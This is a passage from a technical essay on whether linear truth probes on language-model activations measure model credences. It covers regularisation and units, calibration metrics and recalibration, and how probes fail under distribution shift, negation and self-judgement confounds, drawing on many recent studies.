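The score can also depend on the units of the activations. If the researcher multiplies every activation in the example by 10, a weight one-tenth as large produces the same score with one-hundredth of the penalty. An α of 0.1 then has the effect that 0.001 had before, and the score of the statement in the middle column rises from 0.64 to 0.91. Many researchers therefore standardise the activations first, so that each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The uncorrected mass-mean probe depends on units even without a penalty. Doubling all the activations doubles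 both μ₁ − μ₀ and h, so a sum of 1.39 becomes 5.55 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.996. The corrected version's score stays the same, because S⁻¹ cancels the change.

These changes preserve the order of the scores if they change only the length of w, but with thousands of dimensions a penalty usually changes its direction too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to predict whether Google's Gemma-2-9B will answer "True" or "False", one without a penalty and one at each of three penalty strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They also broke each probe's direction down into simpler features of the model and listed the 30 with the most weight. The lists for no penalty and the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists. In two pairs of Qwen models, Ying and colleagues' finding that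 chat training moves the representation of flattering lies away from that of other falsehoods also depended on the penalty, appearing with an α of 1 but not with 0.0001.

### What comes from the model and what from the builder

The researcher alone determines π₁/π₀, the penalty, the units and the length of training. The likelihood ratio depends both on the model, which computes the activations, and on which statements the researcher writes. If all her false statements put cities on the wrong continent, activations like Agadir's might be ten times as common among true statements as among false ones. If they all put cities in a neighbouring country, the ratio might be only two. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a probe trained on the first set would give Agadir 0.91, and one trained on the second would give it 0.67.

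Only the activation h comes from the model alone. It may well contain a degree of confidence, but the researcher has to choose a direction and a scale to get a single number from it.

Someone who thinks that probes measure credences can reply that all measurement involves conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers, but temperature is still real. Researchers could agree to train on equal numbers of true and false statements, standardise the activations and use the same penalty. Some already borrow one another's settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) copies the penalty of an earlier lie-detection probe from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and gives it as 10. Ying and colleagues list the same group's penalty as 1, perhaps because they define it differently, so copying settings requires some care.

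A shared recipe would make results easier to reproduce and compare. Unequal shares are especially easy to correct for, because the odds formula converts scores from one share to another as long as the likelihoods stay the same. A shared penalty helps less, because the same α shrinks scores by different amounts depending on how well the activations separate. The amount of data also matters. When Bhandari and colleagues fitted a Gaussian-based probe to 1.22 million examples from a small Llama model instead of 20,000, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.61.

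Celsius fixed his temperature scale to physical events, the freezing and boiling of water. Agreeing to train probes on balanced data would not tie their scores to the model's confidence in the same way. It would give every probe's 0.5 point the same definition, the point where activations are equally common among true and false training statements, but the model need not be undecided there. Recalibrating the scores on new statements has the same limitation, because it fits them to how often statements are true.

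A better convention would use the model's behaviour to settle some of these choices. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) propose choosing the penalty this way. They fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B and tested each direction by copying one person's position along it into another person's activation. If the model uses the direction, its answer should move towards the first person's decade of birth. The probe with no penalty fitted the birth years best, but intervening along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty, the error fell to 7.1. The same procedure could help a researcher find a truth direction that the model uses, but the score's scale and its 0.5 point would still come from the labels.

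## What calibration shows about the observer and about the model

Researchers who fit a truth probe usually check whether its scores are calibrated. They collect the statements with scores of about 0.8 and count how many are true. If about 80% are, and the proportions match at other scores too, they can bet on the statements at the odds the scores imply without expecting to lose money. The check uses only the scores and the truth labels, so it doesn't measure the model's own confidence.

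### Measuring calibration

Let S be a statement's score and Y its label, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The scores are perfectly calibrated if, for every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

Since few statements ever get exactly the same score, researchers sort scores into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare each bin's average score with its share of true statements. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements n_b in each bin:

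ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average score in bin b|

Suppose a probe gives 100 statements a score of 0.9, and 80 of them are true. It gives another 100 a score of 0.3, and 20 of them are true. In both bins, the score differs from the fraction of true statements by 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. On real data, the ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

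A low ECE doesn't require a score to separate true statements from false ones. If the probe returned 0.5 for all 200 statements, its ECE would be zero, because exactly half of them are true. The Brier score, the average squared error, does detect this. It splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(s_b − o_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(o_b − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here s_b is the score in group b, o_b is the share of true statements in that group, and ō is the share in the whole set. The first part is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how much the groups differ in their share of true statements, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The third depends only on the statements. In the example the three parts are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

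| Scores for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

### Recalibration changes the scale, not the ranking

A researcher can get from the first row of the table to the second by fitting a function that converts old scores to new ones, using labelled statements kept out of the probe's training. Platt scaling replaces the score σ(z) with σ(az + b) and fits a and b by logistic regression. In the example, a = 0.91 and b = −0.62 convert 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2.

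Temperature scaling is simpler. It replaces z with z/T and fits only T. Every score moves towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1, so temperature scaling can't fully correct the example, where 0.9 has to move towards 0.5 and 0.3 has to move away. Isotonic regression is more flexible than either. It fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared error. In the example, it would replace each score with the share of true statements in its group.

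None of these methods can move a lower-scoring statement above a higher-scoring one, as long as a is positive, although isotonic regression can create ties. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these methods can change it only by creating ties. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) applied isotonic regression to token probabilities in 36 combinations of models and datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, which means the probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy much more closely. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.655 to 0.647, so the probabilities were no better for telling right answers from wrong ones.

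### Calibrated probes in practice

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built linear probes that estimate whether such a judge's verdict is right. The judge writes out its reasoning, including how unsure it is, before giving its verdict. They trained each probe on the activation at the last token, minimising the Brier score against labels for whether the verdict was correct. On new comparisons from the same collection, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.025, against 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 0.075 and 0.174.

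The smaller judge's results also show that better calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. On a separate benchmark, JudgeBench, the judge's probe was still better calibrated than its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.119 against 0.188. But the probe's AUROC was only 0.52, so it was barely better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

Probes have reached a low ECE on other tasks too. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a logistic probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the activation just before Qwen3-14B gives its answer. On new trivia questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. But probes aren't always well calibrated. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes trained on 600 examples per subject had average ECEs between 0.22 and 0.33.

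These comparisons give probes an advantage, because researchers fit a probe to correctness labels but usually use stated confidence without adjusting it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to forecast world events. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. Their probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence, but the two ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage on that test was mostly one of scale, which recalibration can also provide. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied Platt scaling to both probes and output-based measures. An output-based measure then had the lowest ECE, and a linear probe kept only a narrow lead on the Brier score, 0.184 against 0.187.

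Sarfati and colleagues also compared several kinds of probe on the same forecasting model. Probes that learn which tokens to give more weight ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes based on how activations vary together across tokens ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. Because the model was the same, the difference in calibration came from the probes.

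### A calibrated score is an observer's estimate

A well-fitted truth probe estimates P(true | h), the probability that a statement is true given its activation h. Even a perfectly calibrated score may not equal this probability for any particular statement, because it is only the average probability among the statements that receive it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a group of people a risk of 0.6. The classifier is calibrated for that group if 60% of them have cancer, even if everyone in one half has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

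Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 statements, of which 80 are true, and a probe can't distinguish between them. The calibrated score is 0.8 for each. An observer who knows nothing else about the statements should bet according to that score. But the score is wrong as a report of the model's credence, which is 1 for every statement.

Suppose a model is certain of 100 statements, 80 of which are true. A probe that read the model's credences perfectly would output 1 for every statement. Recalibrating the probe would change each 1 to 0.8, which would better predict whether the statements are true but would no longer match the model's credences. A more powerful probe wouldn't help either. If it found something in the activations that distinguished the 20 false statements, it would score them near 0, even further from the model's credence of 1.

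The probe's output and the model's credence can differ even when the model is also calibrated. Suppose the model assigns a credence of 1 to each of 50 true statements and 0.6 to each of another 50, of which 30 are true. A probe that can't separate the two groups should again return 0.8 for all 100. Both the model and the probe are then perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities differ for every statement.

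*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* calibrates its probes against labelled statements, then sets a model's threshold for belief at the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If all of those statements were like the 100 that the model is certain of, the threshold would be 0.8, even though the model is completely certain of every one. Calibration against truth labels also can't show whether a score of 0.5 reflects an unsure model or a weak probe, because a probe that has learned nothing is perfectly calibrated if it returns 0.5 for every statement in a balanced set. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad hope that calibration will help to make this distinction.

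Popular misconceptions create the opposite error. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its activation might also contain information that people often get this sort of claim wrong. If only 10% of the training statements with similar activations were true, a good probe will return 0.1. That score is useful to the observer as a warning, but it is far from the model's credence.

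*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes were far better than P(True) at detecting misconceptions, though no better on ordinary questions. The models may represent these claims as false and repeat them anyway, or they may believe the claims while the probes pick up signs of a typical misconception. Steering six models changed how often they hallucinated by 9.1 percentage points, so the models do seem to make some use of related information. But models also represent what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separated falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, using a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction. A probe trained on enough misconceptions could use such information without measuring the model's own belief.

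Training a probe on truth labels doesn't guarantee that it will detect truth, either. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The scores didn't always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. The paper suggests that the probes may have detected the model's belief. If so, recalibrating them on the model's mistakes, with truth as the label, would move their scores away from the belief we want to measure.

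### Calibration by imitation

A newsreader who reads out a good forecaster's probabilities is as well calibrated as the forecaster, even if she has no opinion about tomorrow's weather. A language model could be calibrated in the same way, and Keeling and Street discuss a warning about this kind of imitation.

Xi and colleagues trained a model to state a probe's confidence estimates. In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated a confidence of 85%. They replaced this with their probe's 66% and edited many other responses in the same way. After training on the edited responses, the base version of the model stated its confidence with an ECE of 0.024 on trivia, compared with 0.178 for the original reasoning model. The low ECE doesn't show whether the model was reporting its own confidence or had only learned to write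 suitable numbers.

Models can also become calibrated without being deliberately trained for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on each of many questions, but only 60% of these answers are right. It could predict text better by lowering those probabilities a little. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using the distribution of each model's sampled answers as its confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. The explanation depends only on training to predict text well, so it doesn't require the model to have doubts in the way a person does.

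However, the adjustment does require the model to represent something about itself, because it has to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* similarly argues that a model with calibrated answers to "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. A model can copy a weather forecaster's numbers from its training text, but that text contains little about which trivia questions this particular model will get right.

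### Labels that track the model

Someone who wants to measure the model's own confidence can therefore use labels based on the model's behavior instead of labels about the world. The meaning of a calibrated score depends on which labels are used. The last column of the table shows what an ideal probe would return if a model were certain that Agadir is in Algeria and gave that answer every time.

| Label | What the calibrated score estimates | Score |
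|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement "Agadir is in Morocco" is true | The chance that the statement is true | 1 |
| Whether the model's answer is right | The chance that this answer is right | 0 |
| The share of repeated answers that are right | The chance that another answer will be right | 0 |
| Whether a second answer matches the first | The chance that another answer will match | 1 |

With the two labels based on right answers, the score is an estimate about the model, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence. In this case the model is certain of its answer and the score is 0. Similarly, a teacher can predict that a pupil will get a question wrong even if the pupil is confident.

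Such a score may not even be very specific to the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained models to predict what fraction of their own answers would be right, but warned that the models might be learning how hard questions are in general. When it compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each predicted its own performance somewhat better than the other's. Part of what they learned was therefore specific to each model, though the paper describes only partial success.

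Xi and colleagues' probe has a related limitation. It was good at distinguishing questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650. Suppose the model had also answered "Glasgow" to the City of Culture question and received a score close to York's 0.66. Both scores could be sensible estimates of how often the model gets such questions right, but they couldn't both be the model's credences in the two answers, because only one city was first and the scores add up to more than 1.

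Agreement comes closest to what we want, because we can check whether two answers match without knowing where Agadir is. Zollo and colleagues trained a probe to predict such matches from the activation at the last token of the first answer. They proved that, after isotonic regression, the calibration error relative to agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, however poor the original score is. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict a similar quantity, how much a model's answers vary in meaning. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its answers varied much less. The variation predicted by the probe also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

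Even so, agreement can differ from credence. Suppose a model has credences of 0.40 in Morocco, 0.35 in Algeria and 0.25 in Tunisia. If training rewards only correct answers, always answering "Morocco" earns an average reward of 0.40. Giving each answer with probability equal to its credence earns 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. Training therefore encourages the model to answer "Morocco" every time. If it does, its agreement will be 1, and a perfectly calibrated agreement probe will return 1, even though the model's credence in Morocco is only 0.40.

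An outside observer can also predict agreement without the model's activations. Zollo and colleagues gave the questions and answers to a different, small model from Google and trained the same kind of probe on its activations. The average ECE was 0.083, against 0.084 with the original model's activations, and the AUROC was 0.705, against 0.708. The original activations might still contain credences, but the original probe's success at this task is no evidence that it has found them, since a probe on another model that read the same text does about as well.

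According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), finding out what a probe measures requires test cases in which the possible targets have different values. A confident mistake separates agreement from correctness, and a guess that the model makes every time separates agreement from credence, but a high average score on ordinary trivia questions does not separate agreement from either.

### Does a credence have to be calibrated?

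People are often overconfident, but they still have credences. A quiz contestant who is sure of every answer and gets 80% right has credences that are too high. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the organisers add 100 easy questions and she answers them all correctly, her calibration improves even though her credences in the original answers haven't changed.

The same should hold for a language model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were no longer reliably calibrated after further training to follow instructions, nor were base models when they reasoned step by step before answering. It would be odd to infer that a model has credences when it gives a one-word answer but loses them when it writes out its reasoning. The changes may have made its credences less accurate, or they may have affected only how it turns credences into answers.

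The principle of charity probably limits how badly calibrated credences can be. But it only requires a speaker to be mostly right about simple matters, which is a much weaker requirement than having a low expected calibration error (ECE) on difficult ones.

An overconfident raw score can therefore be better evidence about a model than a calibrated one. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile only if its credence is above 0.9. It answers every question in a set and gets 80% right. A raw score of 0.95 would predict this behaviour, provided the model acts to maximize its expected points. Recalibrating the score to 0.8 would make it match the model's accuracy, but it would then wrongly predict that the model declines to answer.

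## Whether calibration survives a change of questions

Researchers usually check a probe's calibration on held-out statements from the dataset they trained it on. But someone who wants to know whether a model believes its own medical advice has to apply a probe to material unlike the probe's training data, a difference called distribution shift. After a shift, a score of 0.8 may no longer mean that 80% of the statements with that score are true, even if true statements still tend to score higher than false ones.

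Credences can be badly calibrated too, so a loss of calibration doesn't by itself show that a probe measures something other than credence. To tell whether it does, we also need to know what changed.

### Three ways the data can change

Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.8 to 100 statements about capitals, of which 90 are true, and to 100 statements about small towns, of which 70 are true. The score is calibrated, because 160 of the 200 statements are true.

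The mix of inputs may change, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a new set contains only the statements about small towns, 70% of those with a score of 0.8 are true, even though neither the towns nor the model has changed. The shift would not affect calibration if the score were exactly P(true | h) for every activation h, but a calibrated score may be right only on average across groups like these.

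The share of true statements may change while the distribution of activations within each class, true and false, stays the same. This is called label shift, and it is why Agadir's score should fall from 0.80 to 0.50 when only 20% of the statements are true. Label shift does not change AUROC, because AUROC compares a randomly chosen true statement with a randomly chosen false one, however many there are of each. If AUROC falls, something else must have changed too.

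The relation between activation and truth may also change, which is called conditional shift. For example, a probe might rely on how familiar the model is with a place. This works when the false statements are mostly about obscure places. But if the new statements are false ones about Paris and true ones about obscure villages, the false ones will get higher scores.

### What reweighting and recalibration can repair

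In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) created each of these shifts artificially so that they knew exactly what had changed. Instead of probe outputs, they used probabilities that language models stated when judging answers, but the statistics apply to any score. They fitted Platt scaling on the old data, measured the Brier score on the new data (lower is better), and then tried a repair.

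| What changed | Old Platt scaling | After the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | 0.324 | 0.256 | Weight the old examples to match the new mix |
| Share of right answers | 0.233 | 0.173 | Correct for the new share, if it is known |
| Relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | Weight the old examples |

The weight of an old example x is w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), which says how much more common such examples are in the new data. As long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same:

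average loss on new data = average of w(x) × loss on old data

In the example with places, each town gets a weight of 2 and each capital a weight of 0, so refitting changes the score from 0.8 to 0.7. The method needs no labels for the new statements, but it needs old examples of every kind that occurs in the new data, and real changes of subject often don't meet this condition. When Afrin and Shihab moved between eight domains, such as mathematics, summarisation and code, a classifier could tell old text from new almost perfectly, and weighting left the Brier score unchanged at 0.362.

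Researchers can also estimate the new share of true items from unlabelled scores. In Afrin and Shihab's artificial label shift, this lowered the Brier score to 0.214. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that temperature scaling with a bias correction, followed by the same kind of estimate, gave most of its text classifiers their lowest calibration error when the mix of classes changed. But a new subject usually changes more than the share of true statements, and on Afrin and Shihab's real changes of domain, the method left about half of the cases worse than the raw scores.

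Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can repair a change in the relation itself without new labels or some further assumption. In their example, the method receives the same input for every statement in the new domain, and either a quarter or three quarters of the statements are true. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so the method must return the same number in both, and that number will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

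A few labelled answers from the new domain help a lot. Fitting a temperature on 16 of them made the Brier score worse in only 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old domain. AUROC stayed at 0.611 because temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores.

A probe's calibration can get much worse on new data. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe predicts whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark, where the old threshold classified 14% of cases correctly. A threshold chosen on the new data raised accuracy to 87%. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing the logit z by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that the probe still ranked cases well, because if 87% of the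 cases belonged to one class, a threshold that put every case in that class would do equally well.

### Negated and reversed statements

The best-known early failure came from a very small change, negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, using simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly after the training data was expanded to include the unnegated versions of the test statements and hundreds of negated statements on another subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in slightly different ones.

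Comparisons of numbers produce an even clearer reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits Marks and Tegmark's probes, which they trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". Accuracy was 7% for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. A classifier given only the wording, without activations, got 0%. It had presumably learned which number words tend to come first in a true "larger than" statement, a rule that gives the wrong answer when the relation is reversed. The probe on the smaller model may have relied on a similar cue. With 7% accuracy, it separated true from false statements very well but labelled them the wrong way round. Recalibration could fix this only by reversing the order of the scores, and a researcher would need labels from the new data to know that the order should be reversed.

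*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes such failures more to the language model than to the probe. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The probes were trained the same way in each model, so the difference came from the models. Model size doesn't fully explain it, because the newer 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the older 13-billion-parameter one.

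### From statements to questions

The same work then applied probes trained on simple statements to questions with proposed answers, using Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, these probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. They were also calibrated on some tasks. The support vector machine, whose method already includes Platt scaling, was the best calibrated.

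Ranking and calibration didn't always improve together. When the prompt included worked examples, the probes generally became more accurate, but no probe's calibration improved on exam questions, and only the support vector machine's improved on trivia. On questions about a passage, some probes became more accurate but worse calibrated.

The support vector machine was still a useful filter that caught many of the model's mistakes, even though it had been trained only on statements such as "The salmon is a fish." Of the model's trivia answers, 55% were right. Among the 80% of answers that the probe scored above 0.5, 64% were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rest were right.

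Sarfati and colleagues report calibration figures for a smaller shift, where the task stays the same but the questions come from a new source. Their forecasting probe stayed roughly calibrated on questions from Sky Sports, where its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064, still below the 0.089 of the model's stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, its ECE rose to 0.140, which means its probabilities were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

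Bhandari and colleagues tested whether better labels help a correctness probe to transfer. A probe trained on ordinary labels can rely on shortcuts, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer. To remove these shortcuts, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the word matched the answer's correctness. A right answer followed by "False" and a wrong answer followed by "True" both count as a mismatch. They balanced the four combinations so that neither the answer's length nor the added word alone helped to predict a match.

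For a small Gemma model, the new probe was slightly worse than an ordinary one on the trivia data that both were trained on, with an AUROC of 0.759 against 0.769. It was clearly better on two other question sets, with 0.745 against 0.654 and 0.653 against 0.541. Across three models, it did better in five of six such comparisons. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Bhandari and colleagues measured only ranking and classification, so we don't know whether a score of 0.8 meant the same probability on the new questions as on the trivia.

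### Why the studies disagree

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) to find out why some researchers report good transfer and others don't. No two of the papers they surveyed had used the same combination of new datasets. They scored each probe by how well it picked out bad answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. The table gives their results for a standard neural-network probe on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions.

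| Training data | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The two layers differ only modestly when their probes are tested on familiar data. When the probes are trained on several datasets from a different task, one still has some value, but using the other is worse than using no probe. The probability that the model assigns to its own answer needs no training, so it scored 0.57 throughout, and almost every probe did worse than that on unfamiliar data.

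Token position also has an effect that is hard to see on familiar data. Averaging activations over the whole answer was about as good as using the last token on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57) but better on unfamiliar data (0.27 and 0.20). Answer length and the method of marking answers matter too. For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.03 when its training data came from many other datasets. When a language model marked the test answers instead of an automatic consistency score, this last score was 0.14 instead of 0.03.

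The two optimistic findings about simple statements and capable models are compatible with the pessimistic ones because they concern short texts, activations from well-chosen middle layers and, for negation, a change that keeps the subject matter the same. But even a short instruction can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge correctness made the direction for some factual tasks almost perpendicular to the original in early and middle layers, while probes for arithmetic were less affected.

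### Does retraining bring the signal back?

Stacey and colleagues also trained linear probes separately on each dataset, and these could still distinguish good answers from bad ones. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that, for most pairs of tasks, the probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned, such as different collections of factual questions. The paper concludes that models represent truth differently in different domains. But two probes can also have different directions because their training sets contained different shortcuts, so the angle between them alone doesn't show that the model represents truth differently.

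Haller and colleagues found a different kind of failure. They altered statements by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. On the original simple statements, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96. It fell as the text became less like the model's training data, even though the researchers trained new probes on each kind of altered text. The decline also occurred on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

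The model's own judgement seems to have become less reliable, because the probability it gave to "True" as an answer became less informative even faster than the probes did. An outdated probe therefore can't explain the result. Retraining the probe helped when Stacey and colleagues moved between ordinary datasets, but it couldn't recover information that unusual wording had kept the model from computing.

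### Judging programs and judging problems

A probe can also transfer well because it measures something simpler than belief. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge whether each program was correct, answering "Yes" or "No". They trained one probe to predict whether a program would pass its tests and another to predict whether the model's verdict was right.

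For Qwen3-Coder, one of the two models, changing the programming language lowered the program probe's AUROC from 0.878 to 0.790 and the verdict probe's from 0.761 to 0.668. When the questions changed from programming puzzles to practical tasks, the program probe had an AUROC of 0.656, not far below the 0.688 of a probe trained on the practical tasks. The verdict probe's AUROC fell to 0.480, slightly worse than chance.

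The program probe did well largely by detecting which problems were hard. In familiar languages, a probe that read the model's activation before the model wrote any code did about as well (0.891) as one that read it after the model had processed the finished program (0.886). When the programming language changed, no method ranked programs for the same problem with an AUROC above 0.64. A probe output that hardly distinguishes working programs from broken ones for the same problem isn't a credence that a particular program works.

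Campos and colleagues also looked for a small part of the activation that controls the verdict. They chose six dimensions so that copying them from one program's activation into another's gave the second program the first one's verdict. In Qwen3-Coder, a probe on these six dimensions held up better when the language changed, falling only from 0.758 to 0.728. In the other model, gpt-oss-20b, copying could control the verdict more than 90% of the time, but in those layers the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to whether the verdict was right. The signal is therefore a poor detector of mistakes, but it could still measure how firmly the model holds a view, because firm views can be wrong.

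### When the model disagrees with the truth

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether a correctness probe tracks whether an answer is correct or whether the model judges it correct. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196) and, when asked whether this is correct, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu collected wrong answers that models judged correct and right answers that they judged wrong, from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, on questions about mathematics and films.

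Lu fitted a mass-mean probe for correctness on one subject, using activations from before the request for a judgement, and applied it to the other subject. A probe for correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher, with AUROCs for this reversed ranking between 0.567 and 0.874.

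A simple model explains how labels for correctness can produce a probe for endorsement. Most right answers are endorsed and most wrong ones rejected, so the difference between these two groups is roughly the sum of two vectors, c for correctness and j for the model's judgement. When the two conflict, the vectors pull in opposite directions:

average score of endorsed wrong answers − average score of rejected right answers = ‖j‖² − ‖c‖²

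If j is longer than c, the probe's output follows the model's judgement when it conflicts with the facts. Lu then estimated the two directions separately. The judgement direction predicted endorsement in the other subject every time, with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below chance every time, between 0.167 and 0.441. Among conflicting answers, scoring below chance on correctness means scoring above chance on endorsement, so the correctness direction also followed the model's judgement.

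Such a probe fails as a tool for catching confident mistakes, but it measures what the model accepts better than we would expect from its labels, in two very different subjects. The result is limited to clear judgements, because Lu left out answers whose probability of "Yes" was between 0.3 and 0.7. Endorsement may also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is. The evidence concerns ranking, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 0.8 reflects the same degree of confidence in mathematics as in films.

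### What a failure means for the credence reading

A probe's scores can stop matching the truth in a new domain for at least three reasons. The probe may have tracked something other than belief all along, such as number words or the difficulty of a problem. The model may encode its beliefs differently in the new domain. Or the model's beliefs may be less accurate there, and the probe may still be tracking them.

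Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by comparing scores with truth labels. A better test extends Lu's. Researchers would collect claims in the new domain on which the model is confidently wrong, judging its confidence by its answers to reworded questions and its choices when mistakes have serious consequences. They would check whether the old probe's scores on these claims agree with the model's answers or with the facts, and then change activations along the old direction to see whether the model's answers change.

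| Explanation | Does the old probe follow the model's judgement in the new domain? | Does steering along the old direction change its answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe tracked something else | No | Probably not in either domain |
| The model encodes belief differently there | No | Only in the old domain |
| The model's beliefs are less accurate there | Yes | In both domains |

If the second explanation is right, retraining the probe in the new domain should yield another direction, and steering along this one should change the model's answers there. Steering alone isn't conclusive, because a model might also use a signal that tracks only familiarity when it answers.

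The evidence supports different explanations in different cases. The reversal on "smaller than" in Llama-2-13B seems to come from a probe that tracked something other than the model's judgements, since a classifier given only the wording fails in the same way. The results on altered text fit a model whose judgements have become less accurate, and so do Lu's results, as far as ranking goes. Stacey and colleagues' results are compatible with either of these explanations, because they compared their probes with the quality of the answers, not with the model's own judgement of them.

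## Whether distance along a truth direction measures confidence

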